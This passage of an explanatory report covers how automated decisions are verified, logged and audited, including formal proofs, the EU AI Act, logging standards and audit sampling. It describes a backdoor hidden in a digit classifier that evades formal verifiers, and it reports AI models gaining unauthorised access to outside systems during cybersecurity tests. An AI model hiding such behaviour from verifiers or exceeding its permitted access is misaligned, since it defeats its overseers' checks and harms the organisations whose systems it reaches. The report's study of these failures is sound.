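1. The verifier adds from left to right and gets 2, then 10^16 + 2, then 2. The format can store each of these numbers exactly, so the interval contains only the number 2, which is the exact answer.
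2. The deployed machine starts with 10^16. It adds 1 and rounds back to 10^16, does the same again, then subtracts 10^16 and gets 0.
3. The machine's answer, 0, lies outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and colleagues show that whenever a machine may add numbers in any order, some order and inputs will make the verifier fail in this way. Sorting the numbers by size first does not solve the problem, and they suspect that the worst order is too hard to compute in general.

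They also turned the idea into an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a few artificial neurons that compute a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or mislabels almost every image, with 0.11% accuracy. In the replay tests, changing the batch size changed a few words, but one of these networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor (GPU), failed on images processed one at a time and worked when it processed ten together.

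Szász and colleagues then tested eight well-known verifiers on the networks. The precision network misbehaves when the deployed number format differs from the verifier's. The three order networks misbehave under different orders of addition, and each is harder to detect than the last.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
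| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

The researchers attribute the successes on the Order 2 network to luck, since none of the methods guarantees them. The misses on Order 3 are less alarming in practice, because that network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried. They still count the network as a failure, because some possible order would make it misbehave and a proof is supposed to cover every possibility.

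The experiment shows what a hostile supplier could hide from an auditor, but not how often networks fail when nobody has tampered with them. Rounding can also make a property fail without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks that never decreases as its input grows in exact arithmetic, but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. An agency might have a proof that declaring more savings never lowers a claimant's risk score, and then find two otherwise identical claimants where the one who declared more savings has a lower score, perhaps only in the last digit. The difference would matter mainly for a score right at the threshold.

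Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect that one would need a fixed environment, in which the machine always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same rounding. The slower software from the replay tests already fixes the order of addition.

### What TorchLean adds and leaves open

A mismatch can also arise before the network runs at all. Engineers typically build a network in one program, export it to another format and verify the exported copy. Each conversion may change something, such as how the software treats the edges of an image, and the proof then applies to a slightly different network. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, address this with a single description of the network for both running it and proving things about it. They wrote TorchLean in Lean, a programming language in which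 a computer checks every step of a proof. It works roughly as follows:

1. TorchLean converts the network into a graph of basic operations, each with an exact mathematical definition.
2. Another tool, which nobody has to trust, searches for bounds on the network's outputs and writes them into a certificate.
3. Lean checks the certificate against the graph. If the check succeeds, the property holds for the graph.

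George and colleagues tried this on a simple classifier that correctly labelled 349 of 360 test images of digits. For 318 of the images, Lean confirmed that changing each input value by up to 0.02 could not make the classifier mislabel the image. Checking took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. The classifier is tiny by current standards. On a harder set of 30 problems, TorchLean's own methods proved at most six, while an outside tool proved 13.

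TorchLean also includes a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof can account for rounding, but running a network through that model is extremely slow. One stage of an experiment with a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary software. Running a network quickly requires a GPU, and the proof does not cover the GPU code. TorchLean explicitly assumes that this code agrees with the graph and that the particular chip follows the model of 32-bit arithmetic. Engineers can test these assumptions but have not proved them. TorchLean also covers only some of the operations in modern networks.

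This still helps an auditor, because someone can test the specific claim that the GPU's multiplication agrees with the definition, whereas an unnoticed conversion error is hard even to look for.

### The moon and the training tape

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The radar was picking up its own signal reflected off the rising moon. Smith argues that a proof would probably not have prevented this false alarm. The designers had not thought of the moon, so it would have been missing from both the specification and the program, and the program would still have matched the specification.

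Smith describes another false alarm that could have happened even if every program involved met its specification, because the fault lay in how people used the system. An operator loaded a training tape with a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer. When the main computer developed a problem, the spare took over automatically, and staff briefly believed the attack was real.

Designers can try to describe the users in the model too, but Barwise says modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Designers often specify only what the software does in response to people's actions. Smith warns that they then prove facts about the machine's insides and not about the result that anyone wanted. The housing agency's contractor has this problem. It can prove that no letter goes out before somebody clicks "refuse", but not that somebody considers the claim first.

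Smith points out that people usually trust a program because it has worked in its real setting for a long time, and that a proof adds to this experience but cannot replace it. For the agency, this experience is the audit records of past claims. If a log shows refusals from one account at two desks at the same moment, the assumption about passwords is false, however good the proof is.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

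A different kind of proof concerns one run of a program. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, asked how a public agency could show that it had applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule or people's private data. Publishing the source code would not be enough, because nobody could tell whether the agency had run that code. They proposed combining two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about that data is true and reveals nothing else.

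The agency could use them for the score of 0.81:

1. Before it scores any claims, the agency publishes a commitment to its model.
2. When the claim arrives, it gives the claimant a commitment to the file.
3. The software computes the score, along with a proof that the committed model produces 0.81 from the committed file.
4. The claimant's lawyer checks the proof on an ordinary computer, without seeing the model.

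The agency now can't use a harsher model for this claimant or change the score after the appeal. If every claimant's proof refers to the same published commitment, the agency must have used the same model for all of them. These proofs are much stronger evidence than a replay, which shows only that the saved model could have produced the score.

The proof covers only the calculation of the score. It is just as valid if the agency left the relative's letter out of the file before committing to it. If the model gives higher scores to people from one part of the city, the proof shows that it did so consistently. Kroll and colleagues' method could be extended to some fairness rules, such as a ban on using a certain field, but someone has to write each rule down precisely first. The proof also doesn't cover the caseworker's decision, which comes after the score.

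The other obstacle is computing time. Proofs are easy to produce for a model that adds up a few dozen weighted facts, but language models perform billions of calculations. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training). The proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 claims would keep one machine busy for about 104 days. The agency could instead commit to every file and output, which takes very little computing time, and produce proofs only for claims that go to appeal.

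These systems generally work with whole numbers, so engineers have to convert the model's rounded decimals, and the proof applies to the converted model. *TAO* (2025) avoids the conversion by accepting small differences between runs. The operator runs the model at normal speed on ordinary hardware and commits to the result. Anyone who doubts the result can run the model again. If the two results differ by more than rounding could cause, the protocol uses a Merkle tree to narrow the dispute down to a single operation, which takes little computation to check.

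*TAO* leaves the agency with two difficulties. First, someone has to challenge a false result, and doing so requires access to the model and the claimant's file. Second, a tolerance that is harmless for most claims can matter near a threshold. If the acceptable range for a score runs from 0.799 to 0.801, the protocol cannot determine whether the claim should have gone to a caseworker.

### Checking the log against a formal rule

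The agency can also check what its software did, claim by claim, without proving anything about the code. In runtime checking, a program called a monitor reads the log and compares it with a formal rule. For the rule on refusal letters, the monitor keeps a list of decided claims, which starts empty:

1. When the monitor reads a caseworker's decision and reason for a claim, it adds the claim to the list.
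2. When it reads that a refusal letter went out, it looks for the claim on the list.
3. If the claim is not there, it reports a violation.

A monitor checks the behaviour of the real system, so it avoids the question of whether the software matches a model. It would expose bugs in unverified code, such as those in Verdi, if the log showed their effects. A monitor can also block an action before it happens, as Nian and colleagues' tool does with an agent's calls.

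This method suits some rules better than others. A monitor can check the rule "Every appeal receives an answer within 30 days" on the thirty-first day. If the rule only requires an answer "eventually", no log can show a violation, because the answer might still come.

The monitor knows only what is in the log, so every gap in the log becomes a possible error in its verdict:

| Missing from the log | Monitor's report | What happened |
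|---|---|---|
| The caseworker's decision at 10:16 | Violation | The caseworker did decide |
| A refusal letter that the software sent without a decision | No violation | The software broke the rule |

A more careful monitor would return "unknown" when it detects signs that entries are missing, as the algorithm of Garg, Jia and Datta does. To catch the letter in the second row of the table, it would also have to read the posting company's list.

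### Could proofs make powerful AI safe?

Some researchers want to rely on proofs for far more than refusal letters. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests are not enough for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, because tests cover only the situations somebody tried. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Because the world model can include uncertainty, the guarantee may be a probability, for example that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million.

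In this proposal, the world model is distinct from the world itself, and people must build and examine both the model and the specification. The proposal describes weaker and stronger versions of each. Whether anyone can build them well enough remains an open question.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal proofs can rule out the dangers people fear most. To prove that an AI system will never help make a dangerous virus, researchers would need a model that predicts what any genetic sequence does in a human body, and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Biology has nothing close to this. A proof about a physical machine would also need continuing inspections, since someone could alter the machine afterward. Dickson does not expect progress in AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

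A simple bound shows how much depends on the world model. Let p be the chance of harm that the verifier proves within the model, and m the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

chance of harm ≤ p + m

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure is at most p if its assumptions hold, and m is the chance that they don't. If p is one in a million and m is 1%, the proof guarantees only that the chance of failure in the real world is at most about 1%. A better proof that reduced p to one in a billion would barely change that bound. AI can lower p by making proofs easier to write, but m falls only when someone notices something the assumptions left out.

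Defenders can fairly reply that tests and expert judgement also depend on people's understanding of the world, and that a written world model at least lets outsiders look for what is missing. The false alarm at Thule supports both sides. Nobody had written down the assumption that only missiles would return such a signal. An outside astronomer who read it might have objected, but the designers could have written it down only if they had realised they were assuming it.

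How much a formal proof shows about a system in use probably depends on how much of the world its claim involves. Smith, borrowing a term from Terry Winograd, notes that models work best in "systematic domains" such as warehouse inventories, where people have already defined the relevant objects and relationships. "The agent never sends an email without a grant" fits this description better than "the agent never harms anyone", because the operator's software defines and controls emails and grants. Even for narrow claims, there is no consensus on whether proofs are worth the effort outside a few expensive, life-critical projects, as *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes. A claim that sounds narrow can also fail. In the results of Szász and colleagues, "this network gives the same label to similar images" failed once the machine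 added numbers in a different order.

The contractor's claim about refusal letters is narrow enough for a proof to be worth having. The agency should ask for the proof and a list of its assumptions, then assign someone to test each assumption.

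## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Monitors, replays and appeals all depend on what the log contains, and laws and technical standards limit the housing agency's choice of what to record. If the agency were in an EU country, its scoring model would probably count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Leaving the final decision to a caseworker might not change this. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a legal note (Legal 500, November 2026), reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not in itself stop a system from being high-risk.

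The Act gives separate duties to a system's provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and to its deployer, which uses it. The agency is a deployer, and the company that supplied the scoring model is the provider.

### Article 12 and automatic logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, lists what the logs must help people do:

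- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitor the system after it goes on sale, which is the provider's job
- monitor the system in use, which is the deployer's job

The article's list of purposes does not include helping someone appeal against a decision. A log of scores, errors and model versions might serve every listed purpose without including the summary that the caseworker read at 10:14. The article also covers only what the AI system records automatically, so reasons that caseworkers type into a separate case-management program may fall outside it.

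Article 12 sets minimum contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification. An example is a set of street cameras that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Its log must include:

- the date and time when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data for each search that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results

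Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 faces and report 20 matches. An auditor could use the 20 stored images to find out how many matches were wrong, but not how many wanted people the system missed. Checking that would require at least a sample of the other 49,980 faces, and storing all of them would create a record of everyone who walked down the street.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum uses. Article 12 requires the log to identify these people, but not to show what they looked at or whether they disagreed.

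### Who keeps the logs, and who can ask for an explanation

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the vendor hosts the scoring model and the agency runs the caseworkers' screens, each may hold only part of the record.

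Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case obtained the car's computers five years after the crash. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor in the fifth year might have the design documents but no logs of what the system did.

Article 14 also has a general rule that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This rule covers what overseers can do, so the agency could comply by giving trained caseworkers a working override button and still have no evidence that any of them considered using it.

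Article 86 covers decisions based on most kinds of Annex III system. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person has the right to ask the deployer for an explanation. The explanation must clearly describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not specify which records the explanation must be based on. The agency could truthfully reply that a model flagged the claim and a caseworker refused it because of undeclared income, without mentioning the summary that left out the relative's letter.

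The claimant has no right under Article 86 to see the log itself, although data protection law lets people request a copy of their own personal data. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500 notes that these dates will not change if the technical standards are delayed.

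The Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the agency installed its model in 2026 and never changed it significantly, it might not need an Article 12 log until that deadline.

The logging rules may also become narrower for Annex I products. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains a new provision allowing limits on several duties, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects.

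Article 86 is not in the part of the Act that Legal 500 lists as postponed. But it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in that part, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### What Article 12 leaves open

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Zhao points out that Article 12 also does not establish which records would settle a particular claim. If the agency states that a person reviews every refusal, the article does not specify whether a click is enough evidence or whether there must also be a document log and a written reason. California's SB 524, by contrast, specifically requires police to keep the AI's first draft.

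The logs described in Article 12 come from the AI system itself, so the system under examination produces the evidence. The article also does not require an independent record, a hash chain or a checkpoint held by another party. A provider could therefore comply by keeping a log whose completeness no outsider could test.

The article is vague because it covers exam marking, border control and medical devices, and a list of required fields that suited one of them would suit few of the others. The Act relies on technical standards to fill in the details.

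### The two logging standards

The international standard on AI logging is ISO/IEC 24970. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European copy of an earlier draft, groups the events that should trigger a log entry under operation (such as a user's request and its outcome), automated monitoring (such as signs of bias or a decline in the model's accuracy) and human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the draft also requires times, details of errors and how the system handled them, and, where privacy permits, user identities. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

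The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and connects it to Article 12. Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability a system needs by examining the harm it could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

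Three definitions in the CEN draft affect what an auditor can expect:

- *Traceability*, for Article 12, means that the logs allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system worked like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The scoring model could pass this test while the caseworker misread the file.
- *Integrity* includes completeness, so a vendor that advertises "log integrity" may mean more than the absence of later changes.
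- An *event* can be an expected change that does not happen. A log could therefore include an entry when a refusal letter is due but no caseworker has made a decision.

The last definition is useful because it lets a system record absences, but only those its designers expected. The entry also still comes from the system's own software.

Neither standard was final in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. A Luxembourg government data sheet from July, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), still listed both as under development. The German standards body's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), dates ISO/IEC 24970 to 2026 and lists the European version as a final draft.

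CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. It might appear sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive round of comments. After publication, the European Commission will check each standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A provider that designs its logs before then risks that they won't match the listed standard.

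### Drafts from NIST and the IETF

In the United States, NIST published two relevant drafts in 2026, which Zhao compares with the claims that firms make about agents. NIST AI 300-1 covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. But an agent also includes tools and controls, such as an approval step, and an auditor would also need their versions to check that a firm runs the agent it documented. NIST AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies for an ability rather than the ability itself. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of what an agent did in a given month.

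An IETF draft is more specific about agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how an agent should prove its identity and obtain permission to act. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and its successor goes by the abbreviation AIMS. The July text, published through the IETF (2026), requires every audit event to record at least:

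1. the agent's verified identity
2. the user or system for which it acts, if there is one
3. the tool or resource that it wants to use
4. the requested action, and whether the system authorised it
5. the time, and an identifier that links related events
6. any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision
7. any withdrawal of access or other corrective step, and its cause

The list does not include an email's recipient, which Zhao's method needs to match records. The records must be tamper-evident, but each organisation decides how long to keep them.

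The draft also specifies that a user's click on "confirm" in an agent's chat window does not by itself authorise an action. The agent must obtain a verifiable grant from the authorisation server, which might, for example, send a request to the user's phone. This means the agent does not control the record of approval. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such requests is not well suited to approvals that become necessary mid-task.

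Other drafts deal with the format of the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hash-chained records with optional signatures and cites the AI Act as a reason for them. A separate IETF draft on audit architecture would link a user's intention, the delegation of the task, the authorisation and the action, with optional logging by an independent third party. Making the third-party log optional is convenient for operators, but that log could expose an action missing from all the others. As Zhao notes, even the word "must" in a draft of this kind creates no legal duty.

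### Rule 17a-4 and the altered record

Two older regimes specify more than Article 12 does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. Its Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must make, and Rule 17a-4 governs how they keep them. For each customer order, a firm must record details such as the order's terms, the account, the time the firm received it and who entered it. This applies even to orders the firm never carried out, so an examiner can look for customers whose instructions it ignored.

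Until January 2023, broker-dealers that kept required records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. They can now instead keep a complete audit trail that shows when each change or deletion was made and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must also be able to recreate the original record from the trail. For example, if someone changes an order record from 1,000 shares to 100, the firm must be able to produce the 1,000-share version.

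A hash chain alone would not meet this requirement, because nobody could recover the number 1,000 from a hash of the whole record. The housing agency could apply the same rule to its summaries by storing each correction as a new entry and keeping the old one.

The rule has not ensured that all records enter the system. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because employees had discussed business through WhatsApp, personal email and text messages on their own phones, and the firm had not kept those messages.

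### UN Regulation 157 and who was driving

UN Regulation 157 applies to cars that can keep to their lane without the driver's constant attention. Each car needs a recorder that notes when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. It also notes detected collisions and serious failures. Entries carry the date, the time to within a second and, where relevant, the reason. An invented example shows how little data this takes:

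| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System activated |
| 14:31:05 | Takeover request, unplanned event |
| 14:31:12 | System deactivated, driver used the steering wheel |
| 14:31:15 | Collision detected |

These four lines establish that the driver had control at the moment of impact and had taken it about seven seconds after the request. A court would have to decide whether seven seconds was long enough. The recorder is not required to save what the cameras detected, so it would not have replaced the snapshot in the Tesla case.

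Regulation 157 requires that investigators be able to read the data through a standard interface, even after a severe crash, whereas the plaintiffs in the Tesla case needed a hacker to recover theirs. However, the manufacturer still supplies the software that writes the entries, and when the memory is full, the newest entries replace the oldest.

The regulation can be this precise because it covers only who was in control and when. The housing agency could write an equally short list of what to record to show who made a decision and when, but a list for showing whether the caseworker considered the evidence would be much harder to write.

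### The conflict with data protection

Detailed logs help auditors, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so an agency subject to both has to comply with both. A recording of a caseworker's screen, for example, might include the name of an applicant's relative who never applied for anything.

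The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, except where the law requires an organisation to keep the data or the organisation needs it for legal claims. A claimant could not normally force the agency to delete a log while the AI Act requires the agency to keep it. After that, the agency would need another reason to keep it. However, the Act's six-month minimum applies only where data protection law does not provide otherwise, so it is arguable which duty prevails.

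Caseworkers also have privacy rights, and the records that best test whether they review claims properly, such as the documents they open and the time they spend, amount to minute-by-minute surveillance. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer who read an employee's messages, the European Court of Human Rights did not forbid monitoring but held that national courts should consider whether the worker had notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method was available. By that standard, the agency could more easily defend keeping detailed logs for a random 5% of claims than logging every click.

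### Is a hash of personal data still personal data?

Storing hashes instead of text may not solve the agency's problem. Under the GDPR, data are personal if someone can identify the person by means that they are reasonably likely to use, so whether a hash is personal data depends on what was hashed and who holds the hash.

Guessing can also reverse the hash of a longer value than a two-digit risk score, such as a UK National Insurance number. A National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and a final letter from A to D, which allows at most about 2.7 billion combinations (26 × 26 × 1,000,000 × 4). A computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test them all in under three seconds.

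Adding a long random number before hashing stops outsiders from succeeding with this search. The agency has that number and the claimant's file, so the hash is still personal data for the agency. It may not be personal data for an outsider. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that an EU banking authority had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data are not automatically personal for everyone who receives them, because a recipient may have no reasonable way to identify the people.

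By the same reasoning, an ombudsman who receives only a daily root hash covering thousands of claims probably holds no personal data. It would be harder to argue that a list of separate hashes labelled with claim numbers contains no personal data, especially if the ombudsman can look up the claims.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Selective disclosure** allows the agency to prove one detail without revealing the rest. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes this for agents' tool calls, with hashes in the log in place of sensitive values. For the summary, it could work as follows:

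1. The software draws a long random number *r* and computes *c* = H(*r* || summary).
2. It puts *c* in the hash-chained log, and keeps *r* and the summary in a separate store.
3. If the claimant appeals, the agency gives the reviewer *r* and the summary. The reviewer recomputes *c* and compares it with the log.
4. When the agency has to erase the summary, it deletes the text and *r*. The chain still matches, because it was built from *c*.

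After the deletion, a reviewer can tell that a summary existed but not what it contained. An agency could use this to destroy embarrassing evidence in the name of privacy, so each deletion needs its own entry with a date, a reason and the name of whoever approved it. The agency also shouldn't choose alone which details to disclose. Racioppi describes a system still under construction and has not yet measured its cost.

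**Retention limits** can vary with the type of data. If claimants have three months to appeal and three years to bring a discrimination case, the agency could delete most summaries after the appeal period, keep those in dispute, and keep scores, outcomes and model versions for three years. But if a claimant discovered in the second year that summaries often left out letters from relatives, most of the evidence would be gone. Keeping a random 1% of summaries in full, or 100 out of 10,000, would be enough to detect a common fault, but would probably not preserve the summary in that claimant's case.

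Separate custody places sensitive records with someone who has no reason to misuse them. An internal audit office could hold the log of documents that caseworkers open, and release the entries for a claim only when someone appeals. Managers then could not browse the log to rank their staff. The agency would have to pay for a second secure store, and reviewers would wait longer for records. If the custodian lost the records, some statements about the reviews could no longer be confirmed or refuted.

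The main regimes compare as follows. SEC retention periods vary by type of record, and the table gives the two most common.

| Regime | What is recorded | By whom | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring, with no general list of fields | The AI system; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | At least six months, subject to other law | Authorities on request; affected people can ask for an explanation |
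| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Also times of use, database, matched inputs and verifiers | As above | As above | As above |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Errors, requests, monitoring alerts and human interventions | The system's logging component | Long term only where law requires it | Authorised parties able to protect and delete the data |
| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Events that the provider selects by analysing risks | The AI system | For irreversible harm, until someone can identify and trace it | Authorities and the provider, to verify how the system worked |
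| AIMS (July 2026 text) | Seven minimum fields for each audit event | The organisation running the agent | As its security policy states | Not specified |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Orders, accounts and business messages, with any changes | The broker-dealer | Three or six years | The SEC and other securities regulators |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergencies and failures | A recorder in the car | Until newer entries replace them, subject to national law | Those whom national law allows |

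## How audits and assurance are carried out and what they find

The housing agency could keep every log that the AI Act requires without anyone ever reading them. If it wants claimants to believe that a person reviews every refusal, somebody has to compare that claim with the evidence. Organisations mainly use five methods, which differ in what the auditor can look at:

| Method | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss |
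|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Logs, source code, staff and anything else the organisation has | Which rules people or software broke, case by case | Problems that managers would rather not find |
| Testing from outside through queries | The system's answers to inputs that the tester chooses | How the system treats those inputs | Why it gives those answers, and what staff do with them |
| Third-party audit with privileged access | Internal documents, logs, code or interviews | Whether a particular claim holds up | Anything the organisation doesn't share |
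| Certification of a management system | Policies, risk assessments and samples of how staff follow them | Whether the organisation has working procedures for managing AI | Whether a given decision was right |
| Assurance engagement | Evidence that an accountant gathers against agreed criteria | Whether a statement meets the criteria, at a stated level of assurance | Matters that the criteria leave out |

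### Internal audit and a search that missed an incident

Internal auditors work for the organisation but not for the team under review. They can usually see more than any outsider and don't need a contract to open the document log or question a caseworker, but they still have to decide what to examine.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a review of test records that missed an incident. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident, from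 January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, and no others that were as serious.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but there were only four. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). All four also came from tests that one outside partner had built, so other kinds of incidents might be harder to find.

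### Testing from outside

A tester who is allowed to query the agency's scoring model but not to see its records could submit 200 pairs of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's postcode. If the model flags 30 of the claims from one part of the city and 12 of the matching claims from another, the tester has good evidence that the postcode affects the score.

This method can expose a fault that nobody recorded, because it doesn't depend on the agency's log. The method doesn't show how many real claimants the fault affected, or whether caseworkers noticed it and approved their claims anyway.

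### Certificates, assurance and safety cases

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. An independent certifier checks whether an organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and looks at samples, then normally issues a certificate for three years and visits every year. The certificate covers the organisation's management, not its AI system. The agency could hold a certificate while some caseworkers refused claims without reading them, if it had procedures for finding and correcting such problems.

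An assurance engagement leads to a conclusion about a particular statement, such as "the agency complied with R-1 in March". ISAE 3000 has two levels:

- *Reasonable assurance*: the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the agency complied in all material respects.
- *Limited assurance*: the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the agency had not complied.

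For limited assurance, the accountant might interview managers and compare monthly totals. For reasonable assurance, they would probably also test the controls over the document log and trace a sample of posted refusals back to it. ISAE 3000 doesn't attach a percentage to either level. How much "nothing came to our attention" tells a reader depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked, which the reader can check in the report's summary of the work.

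Operators of dangerous technology, such as nuclear plants, often have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar form. Its section on misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims, including "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists ways the assessment could be wrong. An auditor can examine each claim separately and work out which failures would change the conclusion. When a conclusion depends on several claims, small doubts about each one add up. Five independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only a 77% chance of all being true.

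### What 300 clean records show

Auditors rarely have time to check every record, so they draw a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the agency's recorded refusals at random, checks each against R-1 and finds no violations. If a share p of all the recorded refusals broke the rule, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)^300. The auditor looks for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

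(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a random sample of 300 recorded refusals contains none that broke the rule, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. If more than 1% of the recorded refusals had broken the rule, a sample of that size would include at least one violation more than 95% of the time. When a sample contains no violations, 3 divided by the sample size approximates this bound.

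The bound covers only recorded refusals. Suppose the posting company's list shows that the agency sent 10,000 refusals over several years but recorded only 9,500. Up to about 95 of the recorded refusals (1%) may have broken the rule. The auditor knows nothing about the other 500, so has to allow that they all may have broken it too. The upper limit for all refusals is then about 595 out of 10,000, or about 6%.

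A larger sample barely helps:

| Recorded refusals checked, with no violations | Upper bound for recorded refusals | Upper bound for all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| All 9,500 | 0% | 5% |

The auditor would do better to draw the 300 from the posting list. About 15 would have no record, and the auditor could investigate those by writing to the claimants and questioning the caseworkers. If the auditor could establish that all 15 met the rule, the bound for all refusals would fall to 1%.

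The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. An auditor who misses one in five would have to raise the 1% bound to about 1.25%. If the agency picks the 300 files, the calculation doesn't apply, because the agency can pick its best ones.

### New York City's hiring law

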